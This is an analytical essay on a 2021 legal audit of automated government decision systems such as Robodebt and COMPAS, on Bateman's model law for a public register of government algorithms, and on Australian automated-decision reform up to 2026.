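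Parts of the audit's account of the scheme were incomplete or out of date. Bateman and Powles leave out the Ombudsman's April 2017 conclusion that the scheme complied with the law, after which the scheme resumed. They say the government was still contesting the class action, but the parties had agreed to settle in 2020. They also write that there was no public decision to end the system, although the government had announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes.

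The audit gives the law on Robodebt 8 out of 24. Knowledge gets 0 because the public did not know how the system worked, and the letters did not make clear that no official had reviewed the case. Assent also gets 0 because an unelected senior official had authorised the system under the 2001 "computer" provision, and the department did not publish the authorisation. Personhood gets 3 because the audit scores the law, which required proof of each person's actual income, even though the system ignored individual circumstances.

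Basic protections score 1 because people deprived of their money had no right to full compensation without expensive litigation. Contestability scores 2 because challenges to Robodebt eventually worked but took years, whereas a good system would have stopped it within months. Remedial action scores 2 because the government had agreed to repay A$721 million but not to compensate people fully for the harm.

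### What came out later

The Federal Court approved the class action settlement in June 2021, a month after the audit. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest to some of the people affected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reported him as saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

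The royal commission found evidence that the court had not seen. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need a change in the law. By March the proposal going to cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The commission also found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other oversight bodies had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

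Three years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

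In 2024 two claimants applied to appeal, arguing that evidence uncovered by the royal commission showed the 2021 settlement was unfair. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered. That works out at an average of about A$3,800 each before deductions.

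Claimants can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for assessed claims. The litigation funder has appealed over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

The audit's score of 2 out of 4 for remedies still seems about right. The government has paid or promised far more than it had in 2021, but a "strong" score required the law to give people an enforceable right to full compensation as soon as the illegality came to light. The 2 for contestability now looks generous, because officials hid the legal advice that would have helped people win.

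The royal commission's findings also strengthen the case for assent. The commission thought a bill to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Officials avoided the need for a bill by telling cabinet that the scheme required no new law. This would have been harder if every automated system needed its own legislation.

### The other three cases

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited its high-risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could not examine how the program weighed its data because its developer treated that as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court still upheld the sentence. The law scored 4 out of 24. No legislation authorised the program's use in sentencing, and the judges ruled on it without learning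 how it worked. Bateman and Powles also cite an analysis which found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants and 24 per cent of white defendants as higher risk.

In 2015 a British health authority gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app to detect acute kidney injury. About five-sixths of the patients had no connection to that condition, and nobody had asked for their consent. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the transfer broke the law but imposed no penalty and let DeepMind keep using the data. The score was 5 out of 24, mainly because nobody enforced the rules, which were adequate on paper.

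South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition scored 11 out of 24, the highest of the four. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached privacy and data protection law as well as the equality duty. The police's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The law lost marks because no statute specifically authorised the technology and the court declared the use unlawful without ordering the police to stop or to delete any data.

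| Criterion | Robodebt | COMPAS | NHS–DeepMind | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Assent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personhood | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Basic protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Contestability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Remedial action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are less precise than they look. Bateman and Powles chose the cases, wrote the criteria and set the scores. They do not define the difference between a 1 and a 2 on each criterion, and nobody else scored the cases to see whether the results would match. Adding the scores also gives all six criteria equal weight, a choice they never defend.

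The scoring also contains mistakes. Robodebt gets 1 for basic protections in the text but 2 in the final table, and only a score of 1 gives the stated total of 8. Its personhood score is headed "strong", but the sentence below says the law "moderately complied".

The choice of cases limits what the scores can show about the law in general. The audit included only systems that had faced a direct legal challenge, that had a prominent effect on people and whose basic technical features had been disclosed. This leaves out systems that work well and cause no dispute, as well as harmful systems that nobody has discovered, where the law may be failing more badly. The DeepMind case does not clearly meet the legal challenge criterion because, according to the audit, it never reached a court.

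Bateman and Powles found it interesting that surveillance scored highest, since the state has an especially large advantage over citizens in that area. The high score is probably due to the British human rights and equality legislation under which Edward Bridges won his case. The audit says that Australian law offered no obvious way to stop police from using the same technology. A comparison with the DeepMind case, which was also British, suggests that enforcement matters as much as the rules. Bridges knew about the cameras and took the police to court, while the patients did not know about the transfer and depended on a regulator that chose not to punish anyone.

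In their audit, Bateman and Powles overstate what the judges in *Bridges* said about assent. They call the lack of specific legislation "fatal" to the police's case, but in the passages they quote, the judges criticised the content of the police's policies, which suggests that better policies might have been enough. The judges also accepted that the police's ordinary common law powers gave them a legal basis for processing the images. The demand for a statute that names and describes the technology is therefore Bateman and Powles's own proposal, which *Bridges* only partly supports.

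All four cases scored 0 for assent and no more than 1 for knowledge. Bateman and Powles expected most comparable countries to do equally badly, so these two criteria do little to distinguish better laws from worse ones. They do show a gap common to all four cases, since the public learned most of what it knows about each system from journalists, researchers, litigants or regulators after the government had started using it.

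## The 2021 model law for a register of government algorithms, and reform since

In the same month, HMI published a possible remedy, Bateman's *Model Law on the Registration of Algorithmic Decision-Systems* (2021). Its six articles would require a government to list its systems on a public register before using them. His accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) gives the reasons for the articles and reports feedback on earlier drafts.

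The memorandum cites the algorithm registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki as evidence that governments are moving towards transparency. It names New York as a third example, but links to a task force on automated decisions, not a register. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up their registers voluntarily, but Bateman wanted to make registration a legal duty for national governments, with a heavy consequence for any agency that ignored it.

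### Who must register, and what the public sees

The duty to register applies to any public body that proposes to use an algorithmic decision-system to exercise a legal power. An algorithmic decision-system is a computerised system that makes decisions or materially affects them. Courts, tribunals and individual office-holders count as public bodies. Private companies must also register if they exercise public authority, so a government could not avoid the law by outsourcing.

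Each system needs its own entry, with five items: the legal authority for its decisions, the name and title of the person responsible for supervising it, its technical specifications, a simplified description of those specifications, and a statement of its effect on legal rights and responsibilities. The technical specifications cover the system's objectives, data, performance criteria and monitoring arrangements. Bateman does not tell agencies how to audit a system, but he expects lawyers, policy staff and engineers will have to examine it before anyone can complete the entry.

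Entries are public by default, and everyone has an enforceable right to search them. A registration authority can withhold part of an entry only if the entry concerns the armed forces, national security or public security, which includes law enforcement. The authority must first determine in writing that publication "would cause serious harm to the national interest", and it must publish that determination. The authority is independent of political direction, and its officers can lose their jobs only for proven misbehaviour, incapacity or legal wrongdoing.

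Under Article 5, if an agency exercises a power through an unregistered system, the result is "of no legal force or effect". Registration does not make a system lawful, and agencies must still comply with other laws, such as those on human rights and discrimination.

### The car park and the airport

The duty covers only systems that exercise public authority, and the memorandum gives two examples to explain this limit. Software that lifts the boom gate at an agency's car park does not need an entry in the register, because opening the gate does not use a power under legislation for a public purpose. Software that opens an airport gate and grants the traveller a visa at the same time does need an entry, because the power to grant visas comes from immigration legislation.

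If the car park's software also issued fines under a parking act, it would need an entry too. It might need one even without fines, because the Model Law also counts powers under the "general law" (the rules that judges have developed), such as a landowner's right to keep people out. To avoid this, the agency would have to argue that its parking serves no public purpose.

An entry for the airport gate might look like this. The two sections of the Migration Act are real and the other details are invented.

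| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Power to grant a visa under section 65 of the Migration Act 1958, exercised by a computer program under section 495A |
| Person responsible | Priya Nair, Director, Automated Border Clearance |
| Technical specifications | Objective: confirm identity and grant visas to eligible travellers. Data: passport details and photograph, live camera image, travel and visa records. Performance criteria: no more than one false match in 10,000; rate of failed matches by age, sex and nationality. Monitoring: officers recheck one grant in 500 |
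| Simplified description | The gate compares your face with your passport photograph and checks your records. If everything matches, it grants your visa and opens. Otherwise it sends you to an officer |
| Effect on rights | A visa lets you enter and stay. The gate cannot refuse you a visa; only an officer can |

A traveller who read this would learn which legal power the gate uses and who is responsible for it, but not how often it makes mistakes, because the Model Law requires the criteria for judging performance but does not expressly require the results.

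The wording on data also needs to be fixed. The technical specifications include "any Data" used to develop or operate the system, and the model law defines data simply as information. Read literally, this would put every traveller's passport photograph on a public register. Bateman presumably meant a description of the data.

### What the consultation changed

Bateman discussed drafts in 15 consultation sessions. The memorandum lists 11 organisations: the Commonwealth and New South Wales ombudsmen, the Australian Taxation Office, three consultancies (PwC, Boston Consulting Group and Ernst and Young), ANU, the University of Sydney, the Gradient Institute, Reset Tech Australia and Boab AI. It lists no group representing welfare recipients, migrants or disabled people, although the ombudsmen handle complaints from all three. Most participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers can't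 tell whether an objection came from an agency or a consultant.

The memorandum dates the sessions to January–April 2020, but the year is probably a misprint for 2021. The Minderoo grant that funded the project began in April 2020, and Bateman said he held the sessions because COVID-19 had made larger workshops too difficult. Participants also received a draft of the Legal Audit, which came out in May 2021.

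In response to comments, Bateman widened the definition of data to include information used to build and test a system, and rewrote the technical specifications around objectives, performance and monitoring. He rejected a suggestion that the law also cover paper processes, in which one clerk assigns a score and another acts on it. He was concerned with the advantage that computers give officials over citizens, which paper processes do not give them.

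Bateman also kept the publication rule, although several participants warned that a system for catching fraud stops working once people understand it. He replied that an entry need not include source code or give away "the secret" of a system, and that the case for disclosing its core functions and data outweighs the case for complete secrecy. His reply is more convincing for some systems than for others. A tax office loses little by announcing that it compares landlords' returns with rental bond records, and the announcement may persuade some landlords to declare their rent. But if it reveals that it flags deductions above $5,000, people will claim $4,900. The memorandum says agencies need not disclose trade secrets, but the Model Law contains no such exception.

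All the participants discussed whether agencies had the expertise to comply. Bateman made no concession, because he wanted the duty to force agencies to acquire that expertise. That might work for a tax office, but a small regulator would be more likely to pay a consultancy to write its register entry, and would then understand its own system no better.

Some participants thought Article 5 was too severe and suggested making agencies liable only when an unregistered system caused harm, or removing the penalty. Bateman accepted that the rule was harsh but called the effect "desirable and deliberate" because it gave agencies a strong reason to register.

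But Article 5 could harm the wrong person. Suppose Hana flies in, the gate grants her a visa, and she starts a job the following week. A year later she learns that the department never registered the gate. Under Article 5 her visa never had legal force, so she has been in the country without one. The department broke the law, and it could now rely on its own failure against her, much as the tax office disowned its letter to Mr Pintarich. A better rule would let the person affected choose whether to have the decision set aside. Agencies would still have a strong reason to register, because people could have refusals, fines and debts set aside if they didn't.

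### Gaps in the text

The Model Law's definition of "use" may exclude many of the systems the law is meant to cover. An algorithmic decision-system includes software that only influences a decision, but the duty to register depends on the "use" of a system, which means its operation "without the direct intervention of a natural person". A tool that only informs an official's decision might therefore not have to be registered. COMPAS produced scores for judges and the South Wales cameras alerted police officers, so two of the four systems in the Legal Audit might escape registration. A language model that drafts decisions for officials to sign might escape it too. A court could instead decide that COMPAS was in "use" whenever it calculated a score without human help, but deleting the definition would remove the doubt.

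The memorandum and the Model Law also differ on secret systems. According to the memorandum, the authority does not publish exempt entries. Under Article 3, the authority withholds only three of the five items: the supervisor's name, the technical specifications and the simplified description. The public could still see, for example, that the police were using a system under a surveillance act, and how it affected people's rights. The memorandum also refers to an Article 2.7 that is not in the final text, so this part of the memorandum may describe an earlier draft.

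A more serious weakness is that Article 5 penalises a missing entry but does not mention a false or outdated one. The authority has no express power to inspect a system or reject an entry. The officials behind Robodebt could have registered it and cited the 2001 provision on computer decisions as its legal basis. Having to publish a legal basis might have made them take their lawyers' doubts more seriously, and it would have given claimants something to challenge in court. But the Model Law would not have stopped the scheme by itself. Unlike the audit's test of assent, it does not require parliament to approve each technology.

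### Bateman and the New South Wales Ombudsman

Bateman's best-documented role in later policy work was advising on drafts of the NSW Ombudsman's November 2021 report. The report also cites his 2020 article and a submission he wrote with Powles to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The submission concerned section 75(v) of the constitution, which lets people ask the High Court for orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth". The Ombudsman wondered whether an agency could lawfully automate a power so completely that no officer was left to sue, and quoted Bateman and Powles's view that liability rules designed to get around the section would be invalid. None of this shows that Bateman's comments changed the report, and the Ombudsman states that all the views in it are its own.

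The case that prompted the report is a useful test of the Model Law. Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, was using software to issue garnishee orders, which require a bank or employer to hand over money it owes to a debtor. Some people with unpaid fines found their bank accounts empty. They complained about the money without knowing that software was involved. The agency began leaving a minimum balance in each account, but 11 months after the Ombudsman suggested it get legal advice about the system, it had not. The Ombudsman then asked a senior barrister, whose advice confirmed its doubts about whether the system was lawful.

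Under the Model Law, Revenue NSW would have had to identify its legal authority before using the software. The people who complained might still not have known to check the register, because the Model Law does not require an agency to tell anyone that a computer decided their case. The Ombudsman thought agencies should tell people when this happens. It called visibility "an essential starting point" but not a sufficient remedy. It did not know how many systems were in use across the state, so it planned to map them.

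Bateman also taught federal officials about using algorithms to exercise legal powers, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Over 1,200 people register for AGD/ANU LawTech seminar*. He gave the seminar with Lachlan McCalman of the Gradient Institute, who, like Bateman, commented on the Ombudsman's drafts. It was part of a series run by ANU and the Attorney-General's Department, which later took charge of federal reform. The seminar is not evidence that he shaped the department's proposals. He seems to have said little in public about AI regulation since 2021, though he has led major projects on the subject, according to his Singapore Management University profile.

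### Federal reform from 2023 to 2026

The Robodebt royal commission, which reported in July 2023, asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language on their websites, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but undertook only to consider the law and the auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

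The department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and received 20 survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to its summary of the *Automated Decision-Making Reform* consultation. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department was still consulting in September, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

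Meanwhile, agencies continued to automate. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has used information collected by human assessors to set older Australians' level of aged care funding. Assessors could not override it, even when it gave less support to someone whose health had declined, and the health department received 834 requests for internal review. A register would not have solved this, because people already knew about the tool and needed someone with the power to correct it.

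A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. This directly contradicted Bateman's 2020 advice. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the bill in August 2026. Two months later the employment department confirmed that it would resume some automated welfare penalties after a suspension of more than two years. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that errors in the computer system had contributed to the suspension, and that advocates doubted the department had fixed the problems.

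### Disclosure rules compared with the Model Law

The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Some of the remaining agencies may not have been using their authority, so it is unclear how many failed to disclose automation. But the public could not tell which agencies were automating decisions, and a compulsory register would help them find out.

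The federal AI policy of December 2025 requires agencies to keep a register of AI uses, but the register is internal and the policy is not legislation. The policy also does not cover rule-based tools, which Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, says are the majority, so Robodebt would not have been on the register.

A new Privacy Act duty starts on 10 December 2026, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Federal agencies and many businesses will have to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions for which a computer program uses personal information, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, so it includes advisory tools that the Model Law may miss. But an agency can describe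 its decisions in general terms, without naming the system, its supervisor or the legal power it uses. Further privacy reforms are in draft, but none of the main changes listed in Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* concerns automated decisions.

The closest federal proposal to the Model Law came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, who introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. It would create a public register overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Chaney's page on the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, also lists human override for high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. A machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, also mentions a general ban on automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. The government is unlikely to support the bill, and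 OPAX records no progress since it was introduced.

In her policy paper, Chaney proposed publishing more detail than Bateman did, including test results and the weights a system gives to different factors. She would also allow exceptions for commercial secrets and for systems that people could game, whereas Bateman refused to exempt fraud-detection systems. Nearly 80 per cent of the 761 constituents who answered her survey supported mandatory rules, but they may have cared about the subject more than most.

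| Rule | Scope | Publication | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law | Legal powers exercised through software, possibly excluding advisory tools | Public entry for each system, with items withheld on security grounds | Decision has no legal force |
| Federal AI policy | AI systems only | Internal register and a general public statement | No penalty in legislation |
| Privacy Act duty | Significant decisions using personal information, in agencies and businesses | General description in a privacy policy | Privacy regulator |
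| Chaney's bill | Significant automated actions by federal bodies | Public register | Review and audit by the Ombudsman |

An agency's failure to disclose its software does not invalidate a decision under either the AI policy or the Privacy Act duty. Under those rules, Hana would keep her visa even if the department had told nobody about the gate. A person with an unlawful debt from an undisclosed system would need another ground to challenge it.
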